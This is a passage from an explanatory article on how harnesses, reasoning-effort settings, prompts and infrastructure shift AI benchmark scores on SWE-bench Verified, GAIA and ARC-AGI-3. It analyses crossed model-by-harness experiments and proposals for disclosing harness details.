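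That remaining difference can matter, as other results in the Opus 4.6 card show. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, it scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum. Opus 4.5 had scored 62.3% on MCP-Atlas, so the newer model looks 0.4 points better or 2.8 points worse depending on the effort setting. Anthropic used maximum effort throughout its summary table, so it listed the lower score there and put the higher one in a footnote.

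Prompts and interfaces can also affect scores. When Anthropic prompted Opus 4.6 to use its tools as much as possible, write tests first and look for the root cause, its SWE-bench Verified score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on the benchmark from using its newer programming interface instead of the generic one. Each effect is small, but they can add up when two companies use different prompts, interfaces and tools.

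### How far the scores in one launch table can be compared

The Opus 4.6 card lists the new model's SWE-bench Verified score alongside those of four other models. By a strict standard, only the scores of the two older Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, might be comparable, because every other pair differs in a known setting. Even that comparison is doubtful, since Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 score was obtained without extended thinking but includes no such note for Sonnet 4.5.

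Under the strict standard, any difference in settings, however small, is disqualifying. An independent rerun by the testing company Vals AI gives some idea of how large the differences are. Vals AI ran all five models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Its *SWE-bench Verified* uses all 500 tasks and each developer's default settings, with the token limit set to the maximum.

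| Model | Anthropic's table | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | −2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 75.8% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% | −7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 76.4% | +0.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro rises from last place to a tie for second, and the other four models lose between 2.6 and 7.2 points. The top three scores in Anthropic's table are within a point of each other, and the settings can change them by much more than that. If OpenAI used its usual 477 tasks for GPT-5.2, the model's score on the full set could be anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% for that reason alone. Readers therefore can't use the table to rank Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

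Vals AI's scores don't establish the order of the models either. All of them are multiples of 0.2%, as a single run of 500 tasks would produce. If σ is in the range Bjarnason and colleagues found, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1 to 2.8 points. The gaps between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (1.8 points) and between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 (2.4 points) could therefore be due to chance.

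Other comparisons are more reliable. Opus 4.5 leads Sonnet 4.5 by 3.7 points in Anthropic's table and by 6.4 in the rerun, so Opus 4.5 does seem to score higher, though the size of its lead is uncertain. The strict claim is also too strong for the two Opus models, because Anthropic measured the effect of reasoning on the older one and found almost none.

The step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which falls outside this table, gives the strongest evidence of improvement in the series. Anthropic's scores rose by 6.8 points, and the only documented change in the test set-up was the number of runs. Even if each score came from a single run with a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. In Vals AI's harness the gain was 3.8 points, from 78.2% to 82.0%. Opus 4.7 is very probably better at these repairs, but how much better may depend on the tools and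 the reasoning effort.

### Changing the harness or the machine

Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the harness the largest single influence on the result, especially for weaker models.

Brand and Denain collected earlier cases. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-agent harness and 33.2% with Agentless. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for R1 with Agentless, while Epoch AI got 33% with its own tools. The last comparison changed the tester as well as the harness, so the harness may not account for the whole 24.6-point gap. But Brand and Denain directly observed that some models often failed to call the tools they had, and every task on which that happened counted as a failure. Such scores understate a model's ability to repair code, just as strict label matching understated Llama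 2's ability to judge sentiment.

Independent testers revise their methods too. In February 2026 Epoch AI replaced its harness, rebuilt the task environments and changed the token limits. Scores improved significantly, so it reran key models and removed the old results from its default chart. The new harness has a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, because these are common in the industry and have changed little over several generations of models. Including both styles reduces the risk of favouring one developer, although a developer that trained its models on a different kind of editor could still object.

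The machine the agent works on is also part of the format. In 2025, Anthropic found that tight resource limits made as many as 13% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 results unreliable, mainly because the isolated environments ran out of memory. After such failures, it doubled the limits for every model, and infrastructure errors fell below 1%.

Crashes from tight memory lower some models' scores more than others. Suppose a share e of all runs crash at random and count as failures. A model that would otherwise succeed at a rate s then scores s(1 − e), so it loses s × e. If e is 13%, a model that would otherwise score 60% loses 7.8 points, and one that would score 30% loses 3.9. Tight memory therefore narrows the gap between an old model and a better new one, even if both crash equally often. In practice, crashes are unlikely to be random, because an agent that runs larger test jobs needs more memory.

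For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic changed the rule again. It guaranteed each task the resources the benchmark specifies, allowed the task up to three times that amount before stopping it, and kept the original time limits. It ran every task 15 times, in three batches at different times, so that temporary server problems would not distort the whole result. Anthropic's rerun of Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.2%, compared with 54.2% in the table for Opus 4.5. The two-point difference can't confidently be attributed to memory, because the earlier figure may have come from another tester.

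### Testing by outsiders

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also checked 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct fixes. Vals AI later archived its own leaderboard because scores had little room left to rise, with Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%.

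Newer tests have the same problem with settings. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in early September 2026. He found that many of the scores for rival models came from leaderboards or other companies' announcements. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's.

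Marie accepts quoting a published score if the methods match, but he objects that a company may test its own new model in the latest harness at the highest reasoning effort and compare the result with older or lower-effort scores for its competitors. The new model can then look better than it would in a fair test, even if nobody falsifies a number.

One proposed remedy is for outside organisations to run the benchmarks that appear in launch announcements. A company would give the tester access to a near-final model at least a week before release. The tester would run it in a standard set-up and, if the company wished, also in the company's own harness, then publish the scores on launch day. Until such testers exist, the companies could agree on common settings and rerun their current and retired models in them. The reruns would provide comparable scores for older models, which a standard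 for future releases alone can't do.

The main objection to a standard harness is that it is not neutral. Developers train their models with particular tools and, as Brand and Denain note, tune them for some harnesses more than others. A model could therefore do badly in the standard harness because the commands are unfamiliar. Anthropic's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 support this objection. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% in the shared harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. Publishing both scores partly answers the objection, because readers can see the 7.2-point gain from using the company's harness. Epoch AI warns of the opposite risk, that a company may fit its harness to the benchmark.

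Vals AI has already run two models both ways on SWE-bench Verified, and here the developers' own tools did worse.

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (OpenAI) | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |

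These results don't refute the objection, because both products cost less than half as much per task and took about a quarter of the time. They may have stopped sooner or reasoned less. A tester would have to give both harnesses the same budget and effort setting to find out whether familiar tools help. Someone choosing a product may still prefer Claude Code, which scored 2.8 points lower but cost about a third as much.

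## GAIA: testing every model in every harness

GAIA, which Mialon and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a set of 466 tasks for general assistants, at three levels of difficulty. To solve one, a model may have to search the web, read an attached spreadsheet or PDF and calculate something from what it finds. The answers to the validation tasks are public, but Hugging Face keeps the answers to the test tasks private for its leaderboard.

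A model can't attempt these tasks without a harness that connects it to the tools. When Epoch AI swapped the harness for a few models on SWE-bench Verified, scores changed by up to 15 points. A crossed experiment runs every model in every harness, so the tester can measure the separate effects of model and harness as well as the interaction between them.

### Five models, three harnesses, 6,255 runs

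In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace, an independent researcher, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. He ran each model in three harnesses:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it submits an answer.
- Planner-Actor-Rater (PAR) divides the work into three roles. A planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
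- In planner-executor, the model first writes a plan without any tools. It then gets the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

Starace used GAIA's 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 validation tasks. Each model attempted every task three times in each harness, for a total of 5 × 3 × 139 × 3 = 6,255 runs. He left reasoning mode off for every model, scored all answers with GAIA's own program and registered his hypotheses before collecting the data. He also patched the testing software so that Gemini could combine web search with other tools, as the other models could.

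Two of the controls failed. ReAct kept the tools of its standard version, with a web browser in place of the web search and text editor that the other two harnesses had. A fault in Anthropic's programming interface also ended 314 Claude runs, all of them in PAR and planner-executor, and none of these got a clean second try. Starace therefore reports the results in two ways, with the lost runs counted as failures and with the lost runs excluded. These are the Level 2 scores without them:

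| Model | ReAct | PAR | Planner-executor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| Average | 57.1% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 66.2% |

The largest spread is 28 points, between Opus in ReAct (56%) and Opus in PAR (84%). The PAR score excludes 43 lost runs. If Opus had failed all of them, its PAR score would be 69.8% and the spread would be 14 points. If it had solved all of them, the spread would be 31 points. Excluding them assumes that Opus would have succeeded at its usual rate. That may be generous, because the fault arose when a model fetched web pages, so the lost runs may have been on harder tasks.

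The 28 points also include the effect of the different tools. PAR and planner-executor had identical tools, and Opus scored only 1.3 points higher in PAR (95% interval −3.5 to 6.6). Most of the gain over ReAct could therefore come from the tools rather than from planning ahead.

### The best harness depends on the model and the task

Comparing PAR with planner-executor gives the cleanest test of whether the same harness is best for every model. Haiku scored 26.2 points higher in PAR than in planner-executor (interval 16.8 to 35.8), while Gemini scored 10.9 points higher in planner-executor (3.5 to 18.6). Neither interval includes zero, so the best harness very probably differs between the two models.

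The order of the models changes too. GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 20.6 points in ReAct and trails it by 5.8 in PAR. The 5.8-point gap is small enough to be chance, but the change from a large lead to no clear lead is too big to be explained that way.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. With the lost runs excluded, the Level 1 results matched his prediction, with a spread between the best and worst harness of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, the spreads were 26, 22 and 28 points. Two explanations fit the data. One is that Opus already solved over 80% of the Level 1 tasks in every harness, so a better harness could add little. Some models may also have seen the public answers in training, which would raise the Level 1 scores further. The other is that hard tasks reveal abilities that a poor harness leaves unused.

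A second prediction was that planner-executor would be especially good for tasks with attached documents. With lost runs excluded, none of the ten combinations of model and level supported this. However, only 16 tasks had such documents, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini already solved all ten of those at Level 2 in ReAct.

In the Level 2 logs, the models made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct, 8.8 in PAR and 6.4 in planner-executor. When a tool call failed, they still reached the right answer in 38% of ReAct attempts, 57% of PAR attempts and 51% of planner-executor attempts. The rater may catch errors, or a written plan may help a model carry on after a failed step, but Starace did not test either explanation.

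### Splitting the table into separate effects

Statisticians write the score of model m in harness h as a sum:

Y(m,h) = μ + M(m) + H(h) + I(m,h) + e

Here μ is the overall average, M the model effect, H the harness effect, I the interaction and e the noise. We can estimate each effect from the averages in the table, using unrounded values throughout. For Opus, M is its row average minus the overall average (74.0 − 66.2), or +7.7 points. For ReAct, H is its column average minus the overall average (57.1 − 66.2), or −9.2 points. Without an interaction, Opus in ReAct should score about 66.2 + 7.7 − 9.2, or 64.8%. It scored 55.8%, so the remaining −9.0 points are interaction and noise.

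Each part's share of the variation is the sum of its squared effects over all 15 cells, divided by the total for all parts. Each model effect counts three times, once per harness, and each harness effect counts five times, once per model. At Level 2, the sums are 3,823 for the models, 654 for the harnesses and 654 for the remainder, out of a total of 5,131. The shares are very different in other parts of the data (the first row adds up to 101% because of rounding).

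| Scores used | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, lost runs excluded | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| The same without Haiku | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Level 2, lost runs counted as failures | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| The same without Haiku | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| Level 1, lost runs excluded | 89% | 1% | 10% |

Haiku is much weaker than the other four models, so including it makes the choice of model look decisive. Without it, the harness explains more than half the variation in one version of the data and about a sixth in the other. The harness's share of the variation in GAIA scores depends on which models and harnesses the tester includes and, in this case, on how a software fault is handled.

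The Level 1 row shows that a small harness share can hide a large effect on one model. The three harnesses had nearly the same average score, but Haiku scored about half as much in planner-executor as in the other two.

A table with one average per cell can't separate the interaction from the noise. Starace also published intervals for the differences between harnesses, and these imply that noise makes up roughly a tenth of the 13% in the last column of the first row, so most of it is real interaction.

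### Mixed-effects models and paired tasks

Row and column averages are enough to describe a complete table, where every cell has the same tasks and the same number of runs. They work less well when cells have lost different runs, because a harness that lost its hardest tasks would look too good. Repeated attempts are another problem, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. The 258 runs from three attempts at each of 86 tasks therefore carry less information than one run on each of 258 separate tasks would.

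A mixed-effects model deals with both problems by giving each task its own difficulty. Starace used the logistic version, which predicts the probability p that a run succeeds:

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + M(m) + H(h) + I(m,h) + L(level) + u(task)

Each task has its own value of u, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the program estimates. The statistical model is "mixed" because it combines these random task effects with fixed effects for the chosen AI models and harnesses.

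To test the interaction, Starace fitted the statistical model with and without it and compared how well each version matched the data. The test statistic was 122.2 with the lost runs excluded and 83.0 with them counted as failures. If there were no interaction, the statistic would average about 8, the number of terms the interaction adds, (5 − 1) × (3 − 1), and values this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments.

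According to the fitted model, switching from ReAct to PAR multiplied the odds of success by 3.3 for Opus, 1.9 for Haiku and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. Switching from ReAct to planner-executor multiplied them by 3.6 for Opus and by 0.4 for Haiku. Because this second switch helped Opus and hurt Haiku, changing the measurement scale would not remove the interaction. The fitted model has no term for a harness that helps more at one level than at the other, although Opus's results suggest that this happens.

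Testers should also run the harnesses on the same tasks and pair the results by task. The separate intervals for Opus in ReAct and in PAR imply standard errors of about 4.1 and 3.8 points. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, their difference would have a standard error of 5.6 points. Starace resampled whole tasks, keeping both harnesses' results for each task together, which reduced the standard error to about 3.6 points. An unpaired experiment would need more than twice as many tasks to be as precise.

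### Nine benchmarks, mostly in one harness

Starace's results cover a single benchmark. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They ran GAIA, one of the nine benchmarks, in only one harness, so their GAIA scores can't be used to measure harness effects.

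They did compare two harnesses on a few other benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Starace found the same kind of interaction between model families. Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, though their scores were two points apart.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared a generalist harness they built with harnesses designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised harness won 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of research papers. The advantage is well supported on SWE-bench Verified but uncertain on CORE-Bench Hard. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time, but one at least as uneven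 as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time.

Their best-known result is that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The team describes this in their abstract as reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include any ties. Even if none were ties, 36 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 21 heads about one time in five. The result is good evidence that more reasoning often fails to help, but not that it does harm.

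It also comes from small reasoning budgets and few repeated runs. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning, compared with the 64,000 that Anthropic later allowed Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Most combinations were run only once, because repeating the expensive benchmarks would have cost thousands of dollars per model.

### The case for disclosing the harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents' scores on long tasks can't support a comparison of models unless the testers disclose the harness. It also makes the stronger claim that, among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. The paper's reasoning is that the harness controls what the model sees at each step, what happens after an error and when the run stops. A better model may make fewer errors, but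 it can't respond to an error that the harness doesn't show it.

To test the claim, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in a minimal, an improved and a full harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. Moving from the minimal harness to the full one raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same harness scored within 5 points of each other. When their table is split the same way as Starace's, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation, the model for 3%, and interaction and noise for 9%.

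These shares result largely from the experiment's design. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses ranging from bare to elaborate. Removing Haiku from the GAIA table moves the shares in the same direction for the same reason. The experiment shows, as they claim, that a harness can matter more than the choice among similar models, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

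Their evidence that the harness changes how the models rank is weaker. They count six reversals among nine possible comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. The models involved were tied in the first of the two runs.

Their practical proposal is a "harness card" to accompany every score.

| Layer | What the tester reports | Example: the full harness |
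|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, time and step limits | 50 steps of up to 120 seconds |
| Tools | List of tools, their descriptions and error messages | Only tools relevant to the task |
| Context | Size of the context window, summaries, memory | 32,000 tokens, with older steps summarised |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, stopping rule | Up to three tries after a temporary tool failure |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs and the last ten states |
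| Verification | Checks on the agent's work | A self-check at every step |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of allowed tools |

Zhang and colleagues don't think the card alone is enough for a valid comparison. They also want testers to run all the models in one harness or vary the harness systematically. The smallest acceptable design is the same four-cell table as before, with two models each run in two harnesses and everything else unchanged.

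They expect the objection that one standard harness would make cards unnecessary, and reply that no harness is neutral, so readers would still need to know which one was used. They also answer the objection that a model and its harness form one product. They agree that this is true for a buyer, but say that a ranking of models is supposed to isolate the model's contribution.

### A common format for results

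Cards are easier to use if a computer can read them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared file format and a public database with results for more than 22,000 models. Each record describes one evaluation run, including who ran it, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. For agents, it can also describe the tools and sandbox. An optional second file contains the result for every task, which paired comparisons need.

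The format accepts incomplete records and keeps conflicting ones. For example, the database keeps both of LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores, along with the information that explains the difference.

Stored results can sometimes show an interaction between model and harness without new runs. Batzner and colleagues compared the CORE-Bench Hard scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 in two harnesses. Replacing the benchmark's own harness with Claude Code substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's, so the measured progress between these two generations depends on the harness.

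Most records contain far less. Averaged equally across the database's 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the temperature and 27% name the platform that ran the model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results, largely from the same database, and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

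### What disclosure can't tell the reader

Even complete cards would not show how much the format affected the scores. Suppose one company had published Opus 4.7's 55.8% in ReAct and another GPT-5.5's 82.2% in planner-executor, each with a complete card. A reader could see that the loop and the tools differed, but not how much of the 26.4-point gap came from those differences.

Starace's table has the two missing scores. With both models in planner-executor, GPT-5.5 is 0.2 points behind, so the change of harness accounts for the whole gap between the two cards' scores. With both in ReAct, GPT-5.5 is 20.6 points ahead, and the change of harness accounts for only 5.8 points of the gap between the cards. The cards alone are compatible with either reading.

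A typical correction from earlier studies would not help much. Switching from ReAct to planner-executor raised scores by an average of 12.2 points across the five models, but the effect ranged from −6.9 for Haiku to +26.6 for Opus. Applying the average to Haiku would give an error of 19 points.

Some problems would not appear on a card. Kapoor and colleagues used a harness from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer-service test. The code was public, but they discovered only after paying for the runs that the harness's prompt contained examples from the test. They also report that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so two testers could truthfully disclose the same settings but have tested different models. Batzner and colleagues likewise say that their records can reveal a discrepancy but not always its cause.

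Disclosure is still useful because a full description lets another tester rebuild the harness and do the missing runs, provided the models and software are available. Existing records also reduce the number of tests that testers have to repeat. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the results in the database would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents and reasoning models.

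A developer could also try many harnesses, publish results from the one that most favours its model and describe that harness accurately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Their design with two models and two harnesses would be a better safeguard, but only if someone other than the developer chose the second harness.

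## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and now tests models in two harnesses. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. The harnesses differ in how much of its earlier work the model can still see when it chooses its next move. Neither gives the model a code interpreter or web search.

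### The games and the score

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, each game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

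Anyone can play the 25 public games. For official scores, ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set, which it sends only to developers who agree not to keep the data.

The score rewards solving a level in few actions. An action is any input that changes the game, so reasoning costs nothing. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the human testers who completed it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level:

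level score = min(1.15, (human actions / model actions)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that never finishes scores zero. The game score is a weighted average that gives later levels more weight. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) reports a score of 71.43% for a run that cleared five of six levels. Weights equal to the level number would produce exactly that figure, since (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/21 = 0.7143. With these weights, the last two of six levels would make up more than half the score, so doing badly on late levels would lower it the most.

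A typical person scores well below 100%. A player who takes half the baseline number of actions on one level and twice the baseline on another scores 115% and 25%, which average 70% if the levels count equally. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### What each harness keeps between moves

Each move follows the same steps in both harnesses. The harness sends the model the current grid as text, along with the stored history. The model reasons and replies with an action. The harness passes the action to the game, receives the next grid and adds it to the history. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a reply can contain free text but only one action.

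The harnesses differ in what goes into the history and what happens when it gets too long.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grids and visible replies | Kept | Kept |
| The model's private reasoning | Discarded after each move | Sent back with the next request |
| Invitation to write notes in the reply | Yes | No |
| When the history is full | The oldest turns disappear | A summary by the model replaces the history |

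Suppose a model works out on its tenth move that a certain block opens a door. In the Standard harness, it will see that conclusion on the next move only if it included the conclusion in its reply. The harness starts dropping old turns when the history passes 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at most about 40 grids fit. When the harness drops the turn containing the note about the door, the model loses the note unless it has repeated it in a more recent reply. The model can try the block again, but the extra actions lower its score.

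The Provider Adapter harness gives the model back its own reasoning from earlier moves, in the developer's format, which outsiders often can't read. When the conversation grows too long, the model summarises it and continues from the summary. The Google model that Lencevicius tested did this about once every six steps.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones in the Standard harness. OpenAI found this puzzling because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet in the ARC-AGI-3 games it thought for a long time before each action and made little progress (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

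OpenAI blamed the loss of private reasoning and old turns. It built a version of the harness that retained the reasoning and summarised long histories, then ran Sol on the 25 public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

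OpenAI changed both settings at once and reported only their combined effect. ARC Prize also measured the 13.3% and OpenAI the 38.3%, so the tester changed along with the format. The change of tester is unlikely to explain all of the 25-point gain, but it could explain some of it.

Comparisons with other companies' models were less reliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but cautioned that Opus 5 had used the official harness and would probably score higher with a better one. The two scores also came from different games, because Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private set.

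### GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's semi-private scores in both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Format effect | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | +35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | +39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | +45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
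| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | +59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | +80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | +61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Switching harnesses changes Astra's score by 36 to 81 points, depending on the effort setting. The best and worst effort settings are 45.2 points apart in the Standard harness but only 3.2 points apart in the Provider Adapter harness. Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

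The low score at low effort is odd, because Astra did twice as well with reasoning turned off. A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation. It also publishes only one run for each setting, so luck may account for part of the difference.

ARC Prize found that the higher-scoring harness, the Provider Adapter, also used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. Dropping old turns can also raise the price per token, because providers discount recently processed text only when the start of the prompt is unchanged. In an artificial test that Lencevicius ran on a smaller OpenAI model, a harness that dropped old turns cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as one that kept the full history, even though it used fewer tokens.

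### The 92.1 points between Sol and Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own version of the harness, with two settings changed. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, which OpenAI had criticised five weeks earlier for hiding what Sol could do.

News reports repeated the comparison without the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected the site's own launch coverage, which had made the same mistake. These are the semi-private scores in the four-cell form used earlier:

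| | Standard (A) | Provider Adapter (B) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol ("old") | 7.8% | Missing |
| GPT-6 Astra ("new") | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The published gap splits into a model difference in the Standard harness and a format effect on Astra:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7)

92.1 = 54.9 + 37.2

About 60% of the gap is therefore a like-for-like difference between the models, and about 40% comes from changing how Astra was tested. Even Astra's lower score is much higher than Sol's.

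The 37.2-point gap reflects differences in both harness and effort level, because the 99.9% is from high effort and the 62.7% from maximum effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the harness effect is 35.9 points. Choosing the best effort level in the second harness adds the other 1.3. OpenAI says its table shows each model's best score at any effort level. According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch listed 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort.

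A second way to split the gap would be to compare both models in the Provider Adapter harness, but neither ARC Prize's announcement nor OpenAI's launch table gives Sol's semi-private score there. Sol's 38.3% can't replace the missing score because it comes from the public games. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, yet Sol scored higher on them in the Standard harness, so scores on one set can't be reliably converted to the other.

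### Points, ratios and the ceiling

Whether the second harness helped Astra more than it helped Sol depends on the scale. The table shows both models at maximum effort.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 13.3% → 38.3% | 62.7% → 98.6% |
| Points gained | 25.0 | 35.9 |
| Score multiplied by | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Share of the missing points gained | 29% | 96% |
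| Odds multiplied by | 4.0 | 42 |

Astra gained more points, but Sol's score grew by a larger factor. Astra could not have matched that factor, since a score of 62.7% can grow at most 1.6 times before it reaches 100%. Odds avoid this limit, but near 100% they change greatly with small changes in score. Replacing Astra's 98.6% with the 99.9% it scored at high effort would raise the growth in its odds from a factor of 42 to almost 600. The models were also tested on different sets of games, so some of the contrast between them may come from the games.

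The scoring formula gives some reason to prefer ratios for levels that a model completes in both harnesses. If a better harness lets the model finish a level with a fifth fewer actions, the level score grows by a factor of 1/0.8², or 1.56, from any starting score below the cap. But a level that the model completes for the first time starts from zero, so a ratio can't describe the gain. An average score combines both kinds of improvement, so testers should report both scores, not just a summary of the change.

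Guesses about Sol's missing score also depend on whether the second harness's effect is treated as adding points or multiplying the score. If it added 25 points on the semi-private games too, Sol would score 32.8%, and Astra's lead at maximum effort would be 66 points. If it multiplied the score by 2.9, Sol would score about 22.5%, and the lead would be 76 points. The lead in the Standard harness is 54.9 points, so both rough guesses suggest that the Standard harness understates the difference between the two generations in points.

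The same difficulty appears within a single game. Lencevicius examined ARC Prize's published runs of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and counted how often the model cleared a level it had reached.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 39 of 47 (83%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 11 | 3.2 |
| Level 4 and later | 15 of 26 (58%) | 63 of 75 (84%) | 26 | 3.9 |

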